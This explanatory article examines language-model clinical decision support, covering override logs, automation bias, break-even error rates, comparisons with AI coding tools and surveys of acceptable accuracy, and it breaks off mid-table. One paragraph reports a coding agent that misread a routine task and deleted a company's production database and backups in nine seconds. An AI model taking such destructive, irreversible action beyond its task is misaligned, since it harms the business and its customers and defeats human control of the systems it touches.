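# Language models in clinical decision support: acceptable error rates, clinician overrides and automation bias

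## What are language-model decision support, overrides and automation bias?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient while the clinician makes the decision. A recommendation may be a likely diagnosis, a test to order, a treatment, or a warning that two drugs should not be taken together. Hospitals have used such software for decades, mostly to check prescriptions. The newer kind uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs can read a doctor's notes, answer questions in ordinary language and comment on a whole plan of care, but they also make mistakes.

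The usual safeguard is a clinician in the loop, who must review the output before it affects a patient. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often the clinician lets wrong advice through. Both are hard to measure. Many hospitals record overrides, which are clinicians' decisions not to follow a recommendation or to dismiss an alert, but these records are easy to misread.

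### From rules to free text

*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces computerized decision support to the administrative and monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s. "Expert systems" such as MYCIN followed in the 1970s, applying hand-written rules to imitate an expert's diagnosis. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), the programs of that decade were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were rarely used outside universities. Rule-based systems came into everyday use after hospitals moved records and prescribing onto computers. Warnings about doses, allergies and drug interactions are now among the most common forms of decision support.

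A rule has the form "if this, then that". *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a guide for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of a program that suggests a certain antibiotic if the patient is over 65 and has kidney problems. Anyone can inspect such a rule, and it gives the same answer every time. But it covers only the situations somebody foresaw and uses only the data fields linked to it. Sutton and colleagues describe a reminder to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, which depended on an entry in the record's problem list. That entry was missing for 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", so the reminder could not work for them.

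Machine learning replaced some of the hand-written rules with patterns from past cases, but in traditional machine learning, experts still chose which variables the program would use. Language models can process clinical notes directly, so a language model could find the splenectomy in a surgeon's letter. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Many medical products first search guidelines or journals and add the relevant passages to the model's input.

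Language models can also fail in ways that a rule cannot. They sometimes produce plausible statements with no basis in any source, called hallucinations, and they can miss how one fact bears on another. The Cleveland guide gives the example of a patient on high-dose steroids who has a cough but no fever. A doctor knows that steroids suppress fever, but a model might treat the normal temperature as evidence against pneumonia. Such errors are written as fluently as good advice, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* warns that suggestions may influence a clinician's judgment even if they only seem plausible.

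### Three forms of decision support

A **background checker** runs automatically, reading the record as the clinician fills it in and interrupting when it finds a serious problem. AI Consult works this way in the Kenyan clinics that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A background checker can catch a mistake that the clinician never suspected, but the interruptions are a drawback.

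A **second opinion on request** requires the clinician to type a question, so it helps only with doubts the clinician already has. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with chat tools. Left to themselves, the participants mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation. They would scan the answer for one supporting cue and move on. This is less careful than the deliberation that "second opinion" suggests, though a sample of 12 is too small to show how common it is.

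In a **batch review**, software goes through many records or prescriptions at once, with no patient present, and lists possible problems for a clinician or pharmacist to check. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model for this task on English patients' records.

The form of decision support also affects whether a clinician's disagreement is recorded. Dismissing a pop-up usually creates a log entry, but a clinician who disagrees with a chatbot's answer can close the window without leaving a record of the disagreement.

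Use of the on-request kind has grown quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using AI in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Another 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In a November survey by the technology company Doximity, more than half of physicians said they used AI daily (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

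OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the questions were about clinical decisions, mainly treatment, and 13.9% were about diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out, and the study did not examine whether the answers were right.

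### One patient and one recommendation

Anna Berg, an invented patient, is 71 and has pneumonia. Her doctor enters a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin, but her record lists simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Clarithromycin slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, and the higher simvastatin level can cause severe muscle damage, so doctors should not give the two together. A checker running in the background displays a warning and recommends doxycycline, another antibiotic.

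The doctor can accept the recommendation and prescribe doxycycline. She can modify it, for instance by keeping clarithromycin and pausing simvastatin until the course ends. Or she can override it and prescribe as she had planned. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal account of clinical advice on the same three choices.

Whether the advice is right turns on something the record may have wrong. If Berg still takes simvastatin, the warning is correct. If she stopped months ago and nobody updated the list, it is wrong for her, however sound the pharmacology. Leaving modifications aside, that gives four combinations:

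| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right:** Berg still takes simvastatin | Berg avoids a dangerous combination | Berg takes two drugs that can together damage her muscles |
| **Advice wrong:** Berg stopped taking it | Berg gets the doctor's second-choice antibiotic for no reason | Berg gets the antibiotic that the doctor thought best |

Berg may well recover in all four cases. Many patients take a risky combination and come to no harm, and pneumonia sometimes worsens on a well-chosen antibiotic. One patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether the advice was right, so researchers usually ask independent reviewers to examine the chart. In the studies covered in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, groups of doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert and checked the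 clinicians' reasons for overriding against guidelines. An override that passes such a review is considered appropriate.

The software itself can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is harmful or wrong advice, such as the needless warning about simvastatin or, far worse, a recommendation of amoxicillin for a patient whose penicillin allergy appears only in an old letter. An error of omission is a failure to give necessary advice. If Berg had been taking simvastatin and the checker had given no warning, the doctor would have had nothing to override. Omissions therefore don't appear in a log of overrides.

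Clinicians can err in their response too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use a standard definition in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Silence can have this effect as well as a warning, because a doctor who counts on the checker may take the lack of an alert as proof that a prescription is safe. (Lyell and colleagues speak of omission and commission errors by the user. Here the two terms refer to the system's errors.)

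Their experiment shows both effects. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients in a simulated system, with one dangerous drug in each case. With no decision support, the students missed the danger in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the software ran but failed to flag the dangerous drug, they missed it in 78% of cases, more often than with no software. False alarms led them to withhold a safe drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without support. The students could consult a drug reference and had instructions to double-check the alerts. But they were inexperienced prescribers, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair.

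Clinicians may also trust a system more when it has been reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. If that is right, a more accurate model makes fewer errors, but clinicians may be less likely to catch each one.

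Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the clinician ignores correct advice. An example would be Berg's doctor dismissing a valid warning out of habit.

### Measuring the advice

Three measures describe how well a system separates danger from safety. Suppose that a checker screens 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software warns** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
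| **Software stays silent** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct. It is only 45 of 140, or 32%, because safe prescriptions are much more common than dangerous ones. If just 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions were dangerous, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

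Clinicians notice the positive predictive value most because they see the warnings but seldom learn of the cases that the software correctly passed over. When most warnings are false, clinicians develop alert fatigue and become less attentive to all alerts, including the ones that matter. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff describe clinicians losing trust after too many false alarms and then overriding most interruptions regardless of merit. Safety managers worry most about an alert failing to appear, so they tolerate many unnecessary ones.

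All three measures depend on what counts as a correct warning. In the English batch review, Normand and colleagues found that the model detected whether a patient had any medication problem with 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity. But it identified every problem and proposed the right remedy in only 46.9% of the 277 patients. It could flag the right patient and still name the wrong problem or propose an unsuitable fix. These figures do not apply directly to ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many high-risk patients and the model saw only coded entries, without free-text notes.

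### Why an override does not prove an error

An override records a disagreement between a clinician and a system, in which either or neither may be mistaken. Singh and colleagues distinguish five sources of overrides, all of which could apply to Berg's doctor. She may know something missing from the record, such as the abandoned simvastatin. She may have the same facts but judge the risk differently. She may agree with the advice but have no time to act on it during the visit. A clinic protocol may require another drug. Or she may lack the experience to follow the recommendation confidently. In the last three cases, the override is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. It is often impossible to tell from the log which source applies, because clinicians seldom label their reasons this way.

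Acceptance is also ambiguous, because clinicians can accept a recommendation without evaluating it. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. The first checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. The second has never started the drug alone and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count would show two clinicians for the advice and one against, although only the first evaluated it. The example is hypothetical, and Singh and colleagues had not yet published a test of their framework, but their reasoning is not specific to heart failure.

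Override rates have been measured for the older rule-based alerts, and they range from 46% to 96% in the studies that Singh and colleagues cite. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged both the alert and the physician's response. Only 28 alerts were clinically relevant. Physicians followed 13 of those and wrongly overrode the other 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, physicians justifiably overrode 340 and responded inappropriately to 8. The reviewers could not decide whether the responses to the remaining 6 were appropriate.

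In that sample, an override nearly always meant the alert was bad. But Park and colleagues had picked alert types that physicians often overrode, and the reviewers' agreement on whether a response was appropriate was only fair. The result also depends on how poor the alerts were. When a system is usually right, clinicians have fewer bad recommendations to reject, so mistaken overrides can make up a larger share of the total. Even in Seoul, a count of overrides would have combined the 15 dismissals of valid warnings with the 340 justified ones.

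## Why can software work tolerate more errors than clinical work?

Programmers rely on language models even though the models' code often contains mistakes. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company. Between April 2025 and March 2026, AI's share of new code whose origin was known rose from 29% to 69%. Yet AI-written changes failed to build into a working program about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Programmers lose time to these failures, but a change that does not build cannot reach a customer.

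How much error a kind of work can tolerate depends on how easily people can detect an error, how soon it shows, whether they can undo it, how much harm it does and who suffers that harm. Software usually has the advantage on each of these, though there are exceptions in both fields. In a clinic, one busy person may be the only check on a wrong recommendation before it affects the patient.

### Detecting an error

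A software error has to get past several checks before it affects a user. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Static analysis tools search the code for suspicious patterns without running it. A colleague then usually reads the change. All of these checks except the colleague's review take little effort to repeat.

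Tran and colleagues' figures suggest that these checks stop many defects. AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many review comments that programmers had to resolve before submitting the code as human-written changes did. After submission, however, programmers withdrew AI-written changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The review figures are not adjusted for the size of a change, and AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33. Withdrawals also reveal only the more obvious failures, and the checks let some inefficiency through. Over the year, the computing power that AI-heavy functions used grew about 5% more than that of human-written ones, and their memory use about 8% more.

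Human review takes the most effort in checking AI-generated code. In the interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 developers mentioned that AI produces code that looks valid but has bugs that are hard to spot by reading. All the developers combined several kinds of check, and they often split large tasks into pieces small enough to review.

Clinicians have far fewer automatic checks than software developers. A rule can catch clarithromycin prescribed alongside simvastatin, but no program can confirm that Anna Berg's cough is pneumonia, and her doctor cannot test how she will respond to the antibiotic without giving it to her. *Diagnosis through prisms* points out that few diseases produce one unmistakable sign. Research on diagnosis has also lacked a reliable "trigger tool", an automatic signal that flags probable diagnostic errors.

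### How soon an error shows

Software tests can reveal an error before release, while the effect of a treatment may take weeks to appear. Singh and colleagues give blood pressure at 30 days and hospital admission within 90 days as typical outcomes for judging a recommendation. By then, many other things have happened to the patient that could also affect the outcome.

Some clinicians never learn their patients' outcomes. Of 299 ambulance staff in *Prevalence, predictors and outcomes of self-reported feedback for EMS professionals*, only 149 had heard what became of any patient in the previous 30 days. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a German survey of emergency staff, 95.4% said that if they had an official way to find out the hospital's diagnosis, they would use it.

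Feedback can also mislead. Doctors who expect a patient not to recover after a cardiac arrest may stop treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of earlier research, lists this lack of unbiased feedback among the causes of poor judgment. A doctor who followed a model's wrong prognosis would face the same problem.

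A faulty system can also go unnoticed. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that predicted which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would discuss their wishes with them. Its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points during the covid-19 pandemic. According to the oncologist who led the study, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and only a routine check revealed the decline. This was an older kind of prediction tool, but it failed by omission, and a language model's omissions can be just as hard to notice.

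Software errors can linger too. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysis to check 302,600 sets of code changes by AI tools for problems. Maintainers fixed one problem within hours and another the next day, but a bug that crashed part of a popular program lasted 42 days. Of the problems tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

### Reversal, severity and who pays

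Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can often undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. Doctors can undo a mistake only for a limited time. If Berg's doctor notices the next morning that she has prescribed two drugs that interact harmfully, she can stop one of them and probably prevent any harm. But once Berg's muscles have started to break down, stopping the drug does not reverse the damage.

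Most of the problems that Liu and colleagues found were also minor. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the sets of changes introduced at least one problem, but 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but do not necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% could cause a failure, and 4.7% concerned security. These figures leave out some errors, because static analysis cannot check whether a program does what its users wanted.

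Error counts that ignore severity can even lead to opposite conclusions. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), static analysis found defects in 55% of human-written Python samples and 39% of those from an OpenAI model. But a single warning, about using parts of a program meant to be internal, accounted for nearly half of the defects in the human code. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports 341 critical issues per 100 AI-assisted changes and 240 per 100 human ones, based on figures from a company that sells code review.

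Clinical errors vary just as widely in severity. A needless switch to a second-choice antibiotic may do no harm, while amoxicillin can kill a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. Unlike in software work, ordinary decisions can lead to the worst outcomes.

The person who saves time by using a tool may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. A programming team often has to fix its own bugs. A doctor who accepts bad advice may face a complaint or a lawsuit, but the patient suffers the injury. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a mathematical example of how this can distort decisions. An AI system completes a task correctly 65% of the time and a worker 75% of the time, but using the AI saves the worker a lot of effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and counts only part of the effort saved, so handing the task to the AI can benefit the worker and harm the employer.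 The numbers are invented, but a tired doctor near the end of a shift has a similar incentive to rely on the AI.

### The break-even error rate

A simple formula combines most of these causes. It has five quantities:

- *B* is the average benefit of one use of the tool, such as time saved, after subtracting the time spent repairing errors that somebody caught.
- *V* is the cost of checking the output once.
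- *e* is the error rate, or the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that somebody catches before they take effect.
- *H* is the average harm from one uncaught error.

*B*, *V* and *H* must be in the same unit, such as minutes or money. An error gets through in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of uses, which is the residual error rate. The average net gain per use is therefore

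*B* − *V* − *e*(1 − *d*)*H*

Using the tool pays as long as this is above zero, or in other words as long as

*e* < (*B* − *V*) / ((1 − *d*)*H*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. It is one way to set a limit on tolerable error, though clinicians who answer surveys about acceptable error may not reason this way.

A hypothetical coding tool is wrong 20% of the time. Tests catch 80 of every 100 errors, and reviewers catch half of the remaining 20, so *d* is 90% and the residual error rate is 2%. The tool saves 30 minutes per use before checking, which takes 10 minutes, and an uncaught bug takes 600 minutes to find and repair later. The break-even error rate is therefore 20 / (0.1 × 600), or 33%. At its 20% error rate, the tool still saves an average of 8 minutes per use.

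*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system used in Kenyan clinics gave harmful advice in 7.8% of the encounters reviewed. In about 4.6% of encounters, the clinician's final record reflected that advice at least partly. The system gave bad advice less than half as often as the invented coding tool, yet its residual error rate was more than twice as high. Clinicians kept only 42% of the harmful advice out of the record, and they may have ignored some of that 42% without noticing that it was harmful.

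In the next table, the benefit and the effort of checking are the same as in the coding example, and only the share of errors caught and the harm are different.

| Share of errors caught | Harm per uncaught error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 minutes | 33% |
| 42% | 600 minutes | 5.7% |
| 90% | 6,000 minutes | 3.3% |
| 42% | 6,000 minutes | 0.6% |

Weaker detection alone cuts the tolerable error rate to about a sixth, and tenfold harm alone cuts it to a tenth. The two effects multiply. Delay and irreversibility affect the same two quantities, because people catch fewer errors in time and each uncaught error does more damage. A user who bears only a tenth of the harm will behave as if *H* were ten times smaller. In the third row, that user would keep using the tool up to an error rate of 33%, although above 3.3% it does more harm than good overall.

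Nobody can convert a muscle injury into an exact number of minutes, so the last rows only show how strongly the answer depends on *H*. The calculation is easier when the harm is rework. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later would take less than about 47 minutes.

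That example also shows a weakness of the simple formula, which assumes that doctors make no mistakes without the tool. The consultants were wrong 15.5% of the time on their own, so a fair comparison counts the errors a system adds and subtracts the ones it prevents.

### What checking costs

If *V* is as large as *B*, the break-even error rate is zero, so even a perfectly accurate tool is not worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the effort of checking, more than the frequency of errors, limits the use of AI in regulated companies. A date copied from a form is easy to check, so a tool that does the copying can be worth using even if a person looks at every result. In work that requires judgment, checking an answer can take almost as long as reaching one.

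Software that drafts doctors' messages to patients can save time or add work. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations from a health system that uses such software. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors who work with one of the researchers say drafts save them about 25% of their time on short messages. Longer drafts can contain so much irrelevant or wrong material that editing them takes longer than writing a reply. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea, and the software suggested changing her diet. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. To see what was wrong with the draft, the doctor had to think the case through from the beginning, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. The study measured editing, not time, so the point at which drafts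 stop helping is still a guess.

A per-use figure also leaves out work such as auditing. Scientific American reports that Stanford spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. A large hospital can spread that work across many patients, which a small clinic cannot do.

The share of errors caught also depends on how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked drafts that were wrong 30% of the time. Reviewers who were told the error rate was 3% checked less and missed more errors. Clinicians who trust a reliable system may do the same. If so, a better model would lower *d* as well as *e*, and the residual error rate might hardly improve.

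A high *d* is not always good, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the tool useless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore fixes the false-alarm rate before calculating how many errors a checker will detect. In the break-even formula, good advice that a clinician wrongly rejects has to count as a loss of benefit, because otherwise under-reliance would look perfectly safe.

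### Risky code and easy clinical tasks

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for a well-known set of 500 real programming problems and ran them on 11,041 AI solutions that had passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of them. In one problem, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

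AI reviewers do not reliably close this gap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written changes, of which 55 were wrong despite having passed the original tests. The models could run the code and write tests. They accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and how much effort it was told to spend. More effort caught more errors and cost more, so *d* and *V* rose together. The researchers deliberately chose errors that tests had missed, and they note that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have required more than the original bug report did. Both studies may therefore overstate how much bad code gets through. Even so, a software team has to achieve and measure a 90% catch rate rather than assume it.

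Some software actions take effect before anyone can check them. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and, in nine seconds, deleted the whole database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company's customers. Restoring old code couldn't help, because the agent had deleted data. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but it shows how large *H* can be when an agent has permission to delete things.

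Some programming errors are as hard to detect as a missed diagnosis and could harm many more people. Suppose a programmer accepts an AI-written update to the program that checks Berg's prescriptions, and the update stops it from recognizing simvastatin when the record uses a brand name. The code compiles and passes its tests, which use only the generic name. No error message appears, and patients are at risk at every clinic whose doctors rely on the warning.

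Some clinical tasks, like the easier kind of programming, produce output that is quick to check. A model that searches old letters for a missing record of spleen removal can display the sentence it found, and a doctor can confirm it in seconds before anything happens to the patient. If the model often points to the wrong sentence, it wastes a little time. Overlooking the letter is more serious, because the doctor then has nothing to check. Even within a single task, the tolerance for false finds can therefore be much higher than for missed records.

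The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the task, and the field is only a rough guide to it. Programmers can often accept a high error rate because much of their work is easy to test and reverse, but they cannot do so when they write a drug checker or let an agent delete data. A hospital has no reason to set one acceptable error rate for every use of a language model. It could reasonably use a model that is wrong one time in ten to find old letters, but refuse to use a model with the same error rate to decide which patients with chest pain can go home.

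## How accurate must clinical decision support be?

An error tolerance threshold is the highest error rate people will accept from a system for a given task. There are three main ways to choose one. Researchers can ask doctors and patients what they would accept. They can compare the harm of a missed case with the harm of a false alarm. Or they can estimate how often clinicians will follow wrong advice and work back from the number of errors that would reach patients.

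### What doctors and the public would accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. It described three tasks and how well people now perform them: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with a sore throat, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. Respondents gave the maximum number of cases they would accept an AI system missing or referring needlessly.

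In the chest pain example, a nurse referred 84 of 100 patients with a true emergency, a sensitivity of 84%, and 66 of 100 patients who did not need referral. Physicians wanted an AI system to catch 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Both groups would let it refer 50 of the 100 other patients needlessly, a specificity of 50%. Both groups also wanted AI to do better than people in the other two examples.

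The figures are easier to compare for a realistic mix of patients. Suppose that 1,000 people with chest pain seek help and 100 of them have an emergency:

| | Emergencies referred | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Share of referrals that are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | 84 | 16 | 594 | 12% |
| **AI that physicians would accept** | 95 | 5 | 450 | 17% |
| **AI that the public would accept** | 100 | 0 | 450 | 18% |

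The system that physicians would accept makes 455 mistakes in 1,000 patients, an error rate of 45.5%. A program that sent everybody home would have an error rate of only 10%, but it would miss all 100 emergencies. This task therefore needs separate limits for misses and false alarms rather than a limit on a single error rate.

Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a program can avoid every miss by declaring everyone sick, but then it is useless. Nobody can prove that a system meets a limit of zero misses, either. If it catches all 300 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

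The respondents could also ask for both fewer misses and fewer needless referrals. Developers often have to choose, because a program that refers more readily catches more emergencies but also sends more healthy people to hospital. In the worst case, the physicians' system would have to refer everybody to catch its last five emergencies, which would add 450 needless referrals, or 90 for each extra emergency. The survey results do not show whether the public would accept that trade-off. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, and few of the physicians used chatbots for clinical decisions, so many were judging a kind of tool they did not rely on at work.

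An earlier and much smaller survey also found a stricter standard for AI. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a Copenhagen hospital where a new program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis on X-rays got its first patient wrong. The team then polled radiology staff, including secretaries, at a morning meeting. The 44 respondents included in the analysis would accept an average error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from human colleagues. These averages exclude a 45th respondent, who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI, and including that answer would raise the AI average to about 8.4%.

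The program's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, and human readers differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases. So the staff wanted AI to make about half as many errors as the program they had just installed, which was already about as accurate as human readers. The poll asked only about "mistakes" and did not separate missed disease from false diagnoses.

The accuracy doctors expect also depends on who will use the tool. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. For a tool that would support their own diagnoses, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Only 38% wanted this for melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers. Self-interest may explain some of the difference, but a lower standard for non-specialists also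 makes sense because a tool can add more when its user knows less.

### Should AI only have to match people?

The argument for accepting human-level accuracy is that if a hospital rejects a program, its patients still get a fallible human decision. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) combines results from earlier studies of a severe kind of stroke, in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Experts reading plain CT scans detected 62% of these strokes, while AI using the scans and clinical information detected 81%, with fewer false alarms.

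Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have such a stroke, the experts would miss 76 strokes and the AI would miss 38. A hospital that required 95% sensitivity, the level Swedish physicians wanted for chest pain, would reject the AI and continue to miss twice as many strokes as the AI would. The true difference could be much smaller, since the plausible ranges for the two sensitivities overlap (64% to 92% for the AI and 48% to 75% for the experts).

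A system that is no better than people can also save time or serve patients who would otherwise wait. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* makes this point in its introduction. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly lower accuracy might be worth it where radiologists are scarce. In their hospital, the program was meant to leave radiologists more time for difficult scans.

One argument for a higher standard is that test results may overstate a system's accuracy. Cabitza (2026) argues that researchers often test medical AI with unsuitable decision thresholds and on data that lack the variety of real patients. If so, a program that matches doctors in a test may do worse than they do in a clinic. Some researchers in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* were suspicious of very high accuracy, although other people wanted AI to work "flawlessly".

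Software errors can also spread further than one person's, because a program can make the same mistakes at every hospital that uses it. Rejecting a wrong recommendation takes effort, perhaps more than setting aside a colleague's mistaken opinion. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool marks as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to reassure the patient and document why there will be no biopsy.

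Many people may care less about accuracy beyond the human level than the Swedish survey suggests. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose between hypothetical systems that were all at least as good as a doctor. Whether a physician remained responsible accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, whether the system could explain its decisions for 27.3%, and how much it outperformed doctors for only 6.6%. Accuracy would presumably have mattered more if some of the systems had been worse than doctors.

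For a system that replaces a human decision, the performance of the person it replaces is a reasonable minimum, with a margin for uncertainty in the system's test results. The margin should be larger where mistakes do more damage. Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020), in *How accurate do you want it?*, propose that required accuracy should rise with the severity of the disease. In the published systems they reviewed, average sensitivity rose from 75% for psoriasis to 81% for knee osteoarthritis and 87% for breast cancer, but overall accuracy fell from 86% to 76% across the same three diseases. Developers may have accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. Only 13 of the 59 papers compared the AI with people, so it was unclear whether most of these systems met a human standard.

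Decision support does not replace the clinician, however, so comparing a program with a doctor working alone cannot show whether it will help. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help if it catches mistakes the doctor would have made, and a more accurate one can do harm if the doctor follows its few errors and rejects much of its good advice.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

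Doctors have long had a method for acting under uncertainty. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. They asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. The answer depends on two quantities, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define as follows:

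- *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated.
- *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have it.

If *p* is the probability of disease, treatment brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is larger when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It is low for malaria, because the disease can kill quickly, and close to 100% for chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, which describes doctors as weighing these harms by intuition.

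The same rule can set the threshold for an alert, where *B* is the benefit of a correct warning and *H* the harm of a false one. Anna Berg, the invented patient, has simvastatin listed in her record, and her doctor prescribes clarithromycin. If the benefit of preventing the dangerous combination is 30 times the harm of a needless change of antibiotic, the checker should warn whenever the chance that she still takes simvastatin is above 1/31, or about 3%. Even if a third of such entries are out of date, that chance is about two in three, so the checker should still warn.

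The probability threshold for treating a patient also implies how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, acting at a 5% probability implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives ratios of 9 for a threshold of 10%, 3 for 25% and 1 for 50%. It also compares programs that screen for opioid misuse. One found more true cases and did best at thresholds below about 18%, while another had fewer false alarms and did best above that. The choice between them therefore depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

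Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe how a children's hospital in Toronto puts this choice to its staff. Before an alert goes live, the clinical team sees how many warnings it would produce at different settings. Their hypothetical example covers 930 cases over ten months, and in 205 of them the predicted event happened:

| | Warn only at high risk | Warn at lower risk |
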